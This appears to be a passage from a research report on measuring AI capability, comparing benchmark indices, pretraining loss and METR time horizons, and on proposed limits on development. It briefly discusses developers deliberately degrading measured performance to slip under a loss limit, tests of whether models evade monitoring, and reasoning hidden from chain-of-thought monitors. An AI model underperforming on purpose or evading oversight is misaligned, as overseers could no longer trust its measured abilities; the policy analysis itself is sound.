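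Differences in training compute are probably a major cause of the correlations, at least among small open models. This suggests that a single capability number will be more useful for distinguishing large models from small ones than for ranking models made with similar resources. It doesn't show whether the benchmarks reflect one ability or many separate skills, because a longer training run could strengthen either.

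Shared training data could also make scores correlate. Developers all train on large collections of web text, in which chemistry, law and computer code appear together. Data common to every model can't by itself explain why one model is better than another, but a model that learns more from it will improve in all these subjects at once, even if the skills have nothing else in common. Developers who select their data more carefully may also improve their models in many subjects at once.

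The choice of benchmarks can make any of these causes look stronger. *g, a Statistical Myth* gives an example with five imaginary tests, in which dropping the one that correlated poorly with the rest raised the general factor's share of the variance from 56% to 68%. The essay argues that psychologists have done something similar for decades by accepting new intelligence tests only if they correlate with the old ones. AI researchers may also do the opposite. Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks get more attention when the best models do badly on them, which would favour tests that don't fit the general pattern.

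### What would separate the hypotheses

Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether its scores correlate with the general capability component. If a deep general ability explains why benchmark scores are correlated, they should, even if no developer has prepared a model for anything like it. It is hard to know what counts as unusual, because developers rarely disclose everything a model saw in training. A correlation could also arise just because some of the models are newer or larger than others.

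An experiment on copies of one model would avoid both problems. Researchers could give one copy extra practice in coding, another in chemistry and a third in visual puzzles, and give a fourth the same amount of ordinary text for comparison. The copies would have the same size, date and earlier training. Researchers would then test all four on a wide range of benchmarks chosen in advance. The theories differ on how practice in coding should affect the other scores.

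| Theory | Expected effect on benchmarks other than coding |
|---|---|
| One ability governs everything (the deep world) | All scores rise |
| Separate abilities (the contingent world) | Scores rise only if the benchmark also requires coding ability |
| Overlapping small processes | Scores rise in proportion to the processes shared with coding |
| Abilities that strengthen one another | Little change at first, but faster learning of other skills later |

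Researchers would have to mix some of the original training data into each copy's further training, because training on one subject can make a model worse at others. They would also need to repeat the experiment with models of several sizes, in case skills transfer more easily in large models.

If practice in coding improved only coding, that would rule out the strict deep world but not Spearman's theory, in which people also have subject-specific skills. To test whether abilities strengthen one another, researchers would then need to teach chemistry to both the coding copy and the comparison copy. If the coding copy learned chemistry faster, even though its chemistry score had not risen beforehand, one skill would have helped another develop.

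## Whether rival single numbers agree: pretraining loss, task length and benchmark indices

If capability were one quantity, different ways of measuring it should rank models in the same order. Agreement between benchmarks is only a weak test of this, because most benchmarks work similarly. Two other measures work quite differently. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and a time horizon measures how long a task can be before the model fails half the time.

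In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that AI companies use pretraining loss to help set limits on development. That proposal made it a practical question whether these numbers agree.

### Prediction as a measure of ability

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, or word fragment, in a huge amount of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". An evaluator gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate" as the next token. The evaluator does this for every token to be predicted, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. If a model gave the last three words probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, its loss would be

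(1.61 + 0.69 + 2.30) / 3 = 1.53.

A better model might give them probabilities of 0.25, 0.6 and 0.2, for a loss of 1.17. Researchers also call this loss log-perplexity and calculate it on text they held back from training.

Loss also measures how well a model could compress a text. A program needs about one bit to store a token that the model gave a probability of one half, and two bits for a probability of one quarter, so better predictions make smaller files.

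Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most seemingly varied AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a model to compress data by predicting it. Prediction might require ability because a model has to do the sum to predict the number that follows "the total is", and knowing what a program does helps it predict the next line. Pachocki thinks new abilities emerge mainly from progress in compression, and therefore proposes loss as a shared measure of general intelligence.

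To improve safety, the proposal would have developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). They would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a stated milestone. One milestone might be a replacement for today's practice of monitoring the reasoning that models write out.

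### OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5

With the proposal, OpenAI published losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. By Raschka's formula, a model with a loss of 0.99 gives the correct token a geometric-mean probability of 37%. This rises to 47% at a loss of 0.76 and 50% at 0.69.

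Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the data, which cover 13 models tested on a fixed set of code from OpenAI's codebase. They fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before that date and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old pace and about five months at the new one.

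The factor of seven is less certain than the acceleration itself. The earlier slope is so small that changing it slightly changes the ratio a lot. If the loss had fallen by 0.032 per year before 2026, the ratio would be about five.

A straight line also describes the earlier years poorly. Much of the fall in loss came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Reasoning models appeared and benchmark scores rose quickly between 2023 and late 2025, but judged by loss alone, OpenAI's models hardly improved in that period, apart from the unusually large GPT-4.5.

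### Tokenisers, test data and comparisons between companies

Loss per token depends on how a developer's tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, divides up words. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of one eighth. If the word is a single token, its loss is 2.08. If the tokeniser splits it into two tokens with probabilities of one quarter and one half, the total loss is still 2.08, but the average per token is only 1.04, even though the model predicts the word equally well.

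Davidmanheim reports that Anthropic's tokeniser produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token of Anthropic's models. A common limit on loss per token would therefore stop Anthropic first unless it were adjusted for this difference. OpenAI staff replied that the adjustment is easy. One solution is to divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens.

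OpenAI also changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published graph doesn't correct for this. If it doesn't, the comparison of those two models may be misleading, but the change came too early to explain the acceleration in 2026.

The test data are another source of doubt. Models can't have memorised code from a private codebase by training on the web. In remarks collected in *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI staff call such code their best held-out data and joke that a model "is its monorepo loss", meaning its loss on the company's shared code repository. But Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small, and that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Recent models also train more on code, which could lower their loss on code without making them better at predicting other text. Because a model's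 loss on one kind of text may not carry over to others, Magnusson and colleagues (2023) designed a test called Paloma that measures loss separately on 546 kinds of English text and code.

The best evidence on whether the choice of code matters comes from open-weight models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the losses of 19 of them on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all newer than the models' training data, and corrected for tokenisers. Losses on the three collections correlated strongly, and Ivanov's main results were about the same with each. Losses on individual datasets within the collections didn't always correlate as well, which is a reason to worry about using a single small codebase.

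Loss is harder to compare between companies than between successive models from one company. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Pachocki in December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. Each company measures loss on its own data in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, not their heights. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test set. But a shared test set would favour the company whose training data most resembled it. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a study of models trained on different collections of text, rejects comparing them by their loss on one fixed dataset.

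### Equal losses and unequal index values

Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects to using it as a limit. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with the same models' scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI. The table gives the figures listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary; the losses are approximate.

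| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 ranks first of the four models by loss but third on the index. The other three have almost the same loss, yet o3 is 22 points ahead of GPT-4o on the index. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but index values of 130, 133 and 140.

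The two measures do agree on GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, neither of which is a reasoning model. GPT-4.5 has the lower loss and the higher index value. This fits Kaplan's view that a low loss sets a minimum for a model's capabilities but not a maximum.

Four models that Kaplan chose to make a point can't show how often loss and index disagree. Ivanov's 19 open-weight models provide a broader test, although all of them are reasoning models. They range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters and came out between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov predicted their values on the public ECI with the formula

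predicted ECI = *a* − *b* × loss + *c* × release date,

where *a*, *b* and *c* are constants fitted to the data. The fit was close, with an *R*² of 0.90. The estimate for *c* was 6.9 points a year, so a model released a year later than another with the same loss would score about seven points higher. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. Progress at a fixed loss was therefore 52% as fast as overall progress, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%.

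On these figures, loss reflects about half of recent progress among open-weight models. The high *R*² is partly due to the wide range of sizes and dates, just as benchmarks are more likely to agree on the order of very different models. Release date is also a proxy for everything that changed over the 18 months, which may include more training on tasks that resemble benchmarks as well as real improvements in reasoning. Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for the leading closed models.

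### Why reinforcement learning breaks the match

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and receives a reward when it succeeds. This makes the steps that led to success more likely. A model can learn this way to break a problem into parts, check its work and try another approach when one fails.

Pretraining loss can't reflect gains from reinforcement learning because evaluators measure it on the base model, before reinforcement learning begins. Two models trained from the same base model therefore have the same pretraining loss, however different they later become. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how developers turned from ever larger pretraining runs to reinforcement learning on existing pretrained models, which produced o1, o3 and GPT-5.

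Measuring the loss after reinforcement learning wouldn't solve the problem. A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it answers, but in a test of loss it must predict each token of someone else's text immediately. Pachocki acknowledges that written reasoning doesn't reduce a model's loss. Later training can even make predictions worse, as Burnell and colleagues found with models tuned to follow instructions.

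Reinforcement learning can also replace some pretraining. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* estimates that newer post-training methods let developers get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining computation. In its example, a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of older post-training performs about as well as one with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of newer post-training. The cheaper model would have a higher loss but about the same index value.

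Loss may be a better measure of a narrower ability, namely how much a model can work out before it writes anything. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that base models with lower losses go on to do more without writing out their reasoning. On this reading, loss and the index disagree because they measure different things, as we would expect if capability has more than one dimension. Someone who believes in a single dimension could reply that loss is measured on unfinished models, and that only numbers for finished models need to agree.

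### Task length in human time

A time horizon does describe a finished model. METR gives a model many tasks, mostly in software, and uses the time that skilled people take on each one as its difficulty. METR then fits an S-shaped curve to the model's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*).

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. A model with a horizon of one hour and a *β* of 1 should succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person 15 minutes and 20% of tasks that take four hours.

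This is the same kind of curve as the ECI's, but the task difficulties come from how long people take rather than from other models' scores. Adding a model to the comparison therefore doesn't change the other models' horizons. Errors in the human times do change them, and for long tasks most of these times are guesses. METR's task collection of January 2026 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and people had been timed on only five of them.

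The choice of tasks matters too. METR's older collection had 170 tasks. To make the new one, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which left 228. The table shows the horizons, in minutes, of the seven models for which METR published estimates from both collections.

| Model | Older tasks | Newer tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
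| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The seven models stayed in the same order, but the weakest models' horizons fell and the strongest models' rose, so progress looks faster on the newer tasks. METR estimated that horizons had doubled every 165 days since 2023 with the older tasks (confidence interval 129 to 211 days) and every 131 days with the newer ones (107 to 161 days). Those rates are equivalent to 4.6-fold and 6.9-fold growth per year. The intervals overlap, and the two trends include slightly different sets of models. METR thinks the newer tasks probably have a somewhat different mix of difficulty, so they measure a slightly different quantity.

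Individual horizons are also imprecise. With the newer tasks, the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from under three hours to over twelve. Its upper limit is 2.3 times the estimate, down from 4.4 times with the older tasks.

METR updated its measurements again in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months (110 days), and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In January, METR had estimated doubling times of 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024, so the new figure alone doesn't show that growth has sped up. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that the update also adds more open-ended tasks, on which models do less well.

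Kinniment and colleagues also include METR's own index, MCI, and describe its statistical model in an appendix. An index and a time horizon from the same evaluator may agree because they share tasks or test setups. If METR's horizons agree with an index that Epoch AI or Anthropic built from other benchmarks, that is better evidence that both measure something general.

Even a well-measured horizon applies only to the kind of task in the test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that 80%-success horizons extrapolated from the ECI are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data on its own work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Real work is messier than METR's tasks, so a one-day horizon doesn't mean a model can replace a day of someone's work.

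### Agreement on order and disagreement on pace

Time horizons, like the index but unlike loss, show a large gap between GPT-4o and o3. On METR's newer tasks, GPT-4o had a horizon of about 5 minutes and o3 about two hours, although their losses differ by only 0.002. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of about an hour, falls between them, as it does on Anthropic's index. Three models are a small sample, but the match is notable because METR and Anthropic use different tasks and methods.

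The index and the time horizon also show faster progress from 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the pace rose by 90% for the best ECI scores and 40% for METR's horizons, and links the rise to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's losses show no such change in 2024, as we would expect if the gains came after pretraining.

Loss and the index agree better on 2026, when progress on both accelerated, though by very different amounts. OpenAI's loss began to fall seven times as fast. METR's assessment of Anthropic, as summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (range 1.3 to 3 times). Anthropic's rate of progress on the ECI had also roughly doubled. These figures come from different companies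 and slightly different periods. They are compatible if index values depend on both pretraining and reinforcement learning, and only pretraining sped up sevenfold.

However, a given fall in loss does not seem to correspond to a fixed rise in index points. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its index value was 10 points higher. If every fall of 0.028 raised the index by 10 points, the rate at which loss has fallen since February 2026 would add about 56 points a year from pretraining alone. The best value on the public ECI rose by only about 20 points in the year after Gemini 3 Pro came out. The two indices are not identical, and GPT-4.5 may differ from GPT-4o in other ways, but rounding cannot explain a gap this large.

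By all three measures, therefore, today's best models are far ahead of those of 2023. The measures give different rates of improvement in between, and loss can rank two models in the opposite order from the other measures if one model has had much more reinforcement learning.

### Limits set on a single number

These disagreements matter more for a limit than for a chart, because a limit allows some models and blocks others. Suppose that in 2024 companies had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.88. They could not have released GPT-4.5, which has a loss of 0.876, but could have released o3, which scores 12 points higher on the index. A limit of 140 on Anthropic's index would instead have blocked o1 and o3 but allowed GPT-4.5.

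Whether a model exceeds a limit on time horizons would depend on the tasks used to measure it. GPT-5's time horizon was 138 minutes with METR's older tasks and 214 minutes with the newer ones, so it would have exceeded a three-hour limit only with the newer tasks.

Loss has a practical advantage over the other two numbers because developers can track it during pretraining and could stop before a more capable model exists. An index value or a horizon is available only once a model can do the tasks. But a base model that satisfies a loss limit may become much more capable with further training, as the index values of GPT-4o and o3 show, so a regulator would have to check it again afterwards.

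Ivanov estimates that a cap on loss could at most halve the pace of progress, assuming the results for open-weight models carry over to leading laboratories. The effect could be smaller if developers responded by moving staff and computing power from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Kaplan expects them to do this and considers it dangerous. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, says that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that Anthropic also worries that companies could use the time under a cap to find better training methods.

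A limit on loss also gives developers a reason to make their models look worse. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite. More subtly, a developer could make a model less confident without changing its first choice. Lowering the probability of a correct token from 0.8 to 0.6 would raise the loss on that token from 0.22 to 0.51, but it would still be the most likely token.

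Auditors could look for such tricks in the training code and data, or train the model briefly to recover hidden abilities. Larsen and colleagues warn that legitimate changes, such as a new tokeniser or training objective, may be hard to distinguish from manipulation. A developer could also manipulate a benchmark index by training a model to fail the questions. Davidmanheim thinks pretraining loss is harder to game than most alternatives.

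Despite these problems, Larsen and colleagues support a limit on loss, though they prefer other ways to slow development. Their main worry is that researchers would build up unused improvements in training methods while the limit was in force, and that capabilities could jump if a company broke the limit or someone stole the methods. They also think it plausible that reinforcement learning on today's base models could produce an AI researcher better than any human. But they expect a flawed standard could be improved, and they would add restrictions on research into pretraining methods.

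Kaplan would replace the loss limit with a capability number for the finished model (such as the ECI), tests of whether the model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. According to Faisal, Kaplan also proposes that outside auditors work inside the companies to check the figures. This is closer to Pachocki's position than it may seem, since Pachocki wanted limits to use other measurements as well as loss.

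Using several numbers still requires a rule for when they disagree. With limits of 0.88 on loss and 140 on Anthropic's index, GPT-4.5, o1 and o3 each cross only one limit, so a rule that stops models that cross either would have stopped all three, while a rule that requires crossing both would have stopped none.

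## Whether the number has meaningful units and weights

A company that has promised to stop at an index value of 160 only needs to know whether its model is above or below that value. Claims that one release was a bigger improvement than another, or that the pace of progress has doubled, also require a one-point increase to represent the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale. An index built from several benchmarks needs weights, and the choice of weights can determine which of two models ranks higher.

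### The same progress on three scales

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no current measure of AI capability guarantees that equal differences in score reflect equal differences in capability. A claim about capability based on a score relies on two inferences, one from the score to whatever the test measures, and one from that to the capability people care about. Both inferences can be imprecise and still support a ranking. If one pupil gets six questions out of ten right and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths. But the scores don't show that the first is 50% better, because that would require both inferences to be nearly exact.

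Changing the scale can change the shape of a trend without changing the models' ranking. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points on the ECI roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the ECI launched. The table shows this rule applied to four hypothetical models released a year apart. The last column gives their expected scores on a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.1.

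| Year | ECI | Time horizon | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 15 minutes | 50% |
| 2 | 140 | 1 hour | 73% |
| 3 | 150 | 4 hours | 88% |
| 4 | 160 | 16 hours | 95% |

Progress is steady on the ECI, but it speeds up when measured in hours and slows down when measured by the benchmark. The two conversion rules let anyone calculate each column from either of the others, so more data of the same kind wouldn't show which column's steps are the right size.

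### The curve behind the ECI's points

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. If the index's S-shaped curve is right, points on the index have a definite meaning. On any one benchmark, a ten-point rise multiplies a model's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same factor wherever the model starts. Epoch AI's published slopes put that factor at about 2.2 on WeirdML and 8.2 on ARC-AGI.

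But the S-shaped curve is an assumption. Lewis points out that Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted the scores about equally well (*R*² of 0.868, compared with 0.864 for the S-shaped curve). With the straight line, a rise from 50% to 73% represents about 1.5 times as large a gain in capability as a rise from 73% to 88%, whereas with the S-shaped curve the two gains are equal. The ECI also assumes that the curve has the same basic shape for every benchmark. Without that assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models.

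The choice of curve matters little for the overall pattern. Lewis found that ECI values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks, so a chart that ignored the size of the gaps would look much the same. The sizes of individual gaps are less reliable. In Ho and colleagues' results, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had been more impressed by the earlier step. Ho and colleagues suggested that the many releases in between made the later step feel smaller, or that their estimates for old models were unreliable. Lewis thinks the sizes came from the modelling assumptions, in which case there is no reason to expect them to match people's impressions.

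### Human time, computing power and money

Time horizons are measured in minutes, which have a true zero and equal steps. But these are equal steps of human working time, and treating them as equal steps of capability has odd consequences. Lewis uses METR estimates of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. The difference is 426 minutes, so on this scale one update was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Claude Opus 4.5. Both estimates are very uncertain, but the same oddity arises with anything that doubles at a steady rate, because each doubling adds as much as all the growth before it.

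Lewis's explanation is that the time people need rises exponentially as a task gets harder for them. A doctoral student in maths might solve in an hour a problem that would take someone else weeks of study, but few people would call the student hundreds of times more capable. If Lewis is right, the logarithm of the time horizon is a better measure of capability, and the exponential curve becomes a straight line. The length of a task also depends on who does it. On tasks that involved maintaining METR's own code, METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as the programmers it had recruited to measure how long the tasks take.

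Employers pay for time, so a model that can do tasks twice as long may be twice as useful for some work. But Lewis notes that as horizons rose from about one hour to five, METR's studies found effects on programmers' speed from −20% to +20%.

The fitting method can also lower a model's estimated horizon when the model's results improve. If an analyst changes Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes, its estimated horizon falls by about a quarter, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and passes 50% at a shorter task length.

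Researchers who agree to measure capability in minutes can test claims about its trend. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, a position paper, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time-horizon data and concluded that growth had already passed its fastest point. Kinniment and colleagues later found that horizons were still doubling rapidly, which counts against that conclusion. But no amount of such data can show that an extra hour represents the same gain in capability whether the horizon is short or long.

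Computing power also has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one method is ten times as efficient as another. Researchers use "effective compute" to express how much computation older methods would need to match a newer model's performance. Lewis argues that a model with ten times the effective compute isn't necessarily ten times as capable, because the scale measures the computation needed to reach a level of performance.

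Lewis considers economic measures the least bad summary, since the price people will pay for an upgrade shows what it is worth to them. But industry totals can mislead. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, attributes the apparent acceleration in AI revenue to Anthropic, whose growth might slow now that it had caught up with OpenAI. Suppose one company earns $10 million and triples its revenue every year, while another earns $1 million and grows tenfold each year. Their combined revenue grows 3.6-fold in the first year, 4.8-fold in the second and 6.7-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

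### Whether the ECI's slope really changed

The same difficulty affects the debate over whether AI progress has sped up. Epoch AI's estimates imply that progress on the ECI became 1.9 to 2.3 times as fast in 2024, depending on the method. Epoch AI also compared four measures of progress. Three accelerated, and two straight lines described them best, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. But several other accelerating curves fitted each of these three measures well, so the growth rate remains uncertain. The fourth, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

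Lewis suggests that a change in the benchmarks could have produced the apparent acceleration. From 2024, researchers released many new tests of maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, as developers began to build reasoning models. If the index came to depend more on what these models do best, their scores would rise faster than their general capability. Lewis found that benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones.

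The time horizon may share this flaw. About a quarter of METR's tasks were single steps of software work, and most of the others required many steps in a row. A small improvement at each step has a larger effect on a long task. If a model's chance of success at each step rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of completing a task with ten independent steps rises from 35% to 60%. In METR's data, progress speeds up around the time models master the short tasks. The lack of acceleration on WeirdML also fits Lewis's explanation, because WeirdML is a single benchmark that separates models less sharply. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, since the index may have correctly adjusted for the sharper benchmarks and measured a real acceleration.

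Nostalgebraist, the blogger who wrote about GPT-3's prompts, raised a different doubt in November 2026 in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The trend in the best ECI score follows whichever company is ahead. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024 and took the lead, so the overall trend sped up. Anthropic's models began to improve about twice as fast only in late 2025, and caught up. In the following invented example, lab L's rate of improvement doubles from 6 to 12 points a year after year 2, and lab M's doubles from 8 to 16 after year 3.

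| Year | Lab L | Lab M | Best score | Gain in best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 117 | 120 | |
| 1 | 126 | 125 | 126 | 6 |
| 2 | 132 | 133 | 133 | 7 |
| 3 | 144 | 141 | 144 | 11 |
| 4 | 156 | 157 | 157 | 13 |
| 5 | 168 | 173 | 173 | 16 |

The best score rises faster every year, and its pace increases 2.7-fold, even though each lab speeds up only once and only twofold. Someone who saw only the best scores might wrongly conclude that each advance was speeding up the next.

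Nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic's change was just the move to large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving later than at OpenAI. METR's assessment, as Mowshowitz summarises it, is more worrying, because it concludes that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. The slope of an index can't distinguish these causes, so METR also used evidence from inside the company. Outsiders can't check much of that evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Even the size of the change depends on how the analyst fits the trend lines. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) found that a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also matched METR's chart quite well.

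The different dates are evidence against the explanation that the ECI exaggerates gains above a certain value. If it did, each company's trend should have steepened when its models reached that value. OpenAI's acceleration began with o1-mini and o1, which have ECI values of about 137 and 143 in Epoch AI's data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already reached about 140 by early 2025, well before Anthropic's trend changed. Lewis's explanation could still be right, because it depends on how well a company's models suit the newer benchmarks, regardless of their ECI values.

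### Two averages, two winners

Evaluators also have to decide how to combine the scores. Suppose models A and B take two benchmarks.

| Model | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 65 | 60 |
| B | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 |

The arithmetic mean is half the sum of the scores, and the geometric mean is the square root of their product. An extra point on either benchmark raises the arithmetic mean by the same amount, whereas the geometric mean treats equal percentage gains as equal, so raising a score from 40 to 44 counts as much as raising one from 90 to 99. The geometric mean therefore penalises A for its weak result. A's lead on the arithmetic mean also disappears if benchmark 1 has less than 44% of the total weight.

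The units matter too. If benchmark 1 gave marks out of 50 instead of 100, A would have 45 and B would have 31 for the same answers. B would then have the higher arithmetic mean, 46.5 to 42.5. B would still have the higher geometric mean, because halving one column lowers both models' geometric means by the same proportion. But a geometric mean makes sense only if zero has a real meaning, so it is unsuitable for combining Elo ratings or ECI values.

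### What Arrow's theorem rules out

An evaluator could try to avoid units altogether by ignoring the scores and combining only the rankings. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about elections that also applies here, with benchmarks as voters and models as candidates. If there are at least three models, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent overall ranking for every possible set of benchmark rankings.
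- If every benchmark puts one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of two models depends only on how the benchmarks rank those two.
- No single benchmark always determines the result.

Averaging the models' ranks, for example, can let a third model change the order of two others. Suppose A beats B on three benchmarks out of five. A has an average rank of 1.4 and B has 1.6, so A leads. Now add model C, which does worse than B on all five benchmarks but better than A on the two that A lost. A's average rank becomes 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B now leads, although A and B have the same scores as before.

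The theorem doesn't make every index arbitrary, because its assumptions may not hold. If a general factor kept models in nearly the same order on every benchmark, a majority vote among the benchmarks would usually give a consistent ranking. An evaluator can also use scores instead of rankings. A plain average of scores meets all four conditions, but the result depends on how much a point is worth on each benchmark. Amartya Sen later showed that the impossibility remains even with scores if each benchmark's zero and unit are arbitrary. Using scores therefore helps only if the benchmarks have comparable units or a meaningful zero.

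*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) examined seven multi-task benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings. It measured how much the order of models differed between the tasks in each benchmark, and how much the final ranking shifted after changes that should have been irrelevant. The more the order differed between tasks, the more easily such changes altered the final ranking.

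The invented models P, Q, R and S from the start of the report show when weights affect a ranking. If the models rank in the same order in every subject, no set of weights can change that order. If their order in maths and coding differs from their order in science and law, Q leads R by 16 points with equal weights but falls behind once maths and coding get more than about 76% of the total weight. An evaluator could make the ranking stable by dropping the subjects that produce a different order, but the index would then cover fewer abilities.

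### The weights in a current index

Version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis gives its nine benchmarks the following weights.

| Category | Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Long business projects | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Work across several business apps | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 5% |
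| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work by typed computer commands | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific work by typed commands | 15% |
| | CritPt | Research-level physics | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge and admitting ignorance | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Very hard expert questions | 10% |

These weights determine how much improvement on one benchmark counts the same as a given improvement on another. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which Artificial Analysis converts to a fraction by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A model therefore gains one point on the index for every 133 Elo points on AA-Briefcase or ten percentage points on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double the effect of a lead on AA-Briefcase without changing the benchmark's official weight. Artificial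 Analysis also freezes a model's rating when the model joins the index, so adding another model later can't change the order of two earlier ones the way adding model C did.

The components of the Artificial Analysis index change often. Under the weights published in June 2026, five benchmarks that have since left the index made up 54% of the total. In August, Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Opus 5 led with 63 on version 4.1.1, but that score isn't comparable with version 5 scores. Raschka's online model gallery lists no total for a model that has only a version 4 score. Artificial Analysis shows progress over time in a separate Progress Index, which uses an item response model.

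In September 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied at 53. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives the figures behind the tie.

| | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 53 | 53 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57% | 59% |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 50% | 63% |
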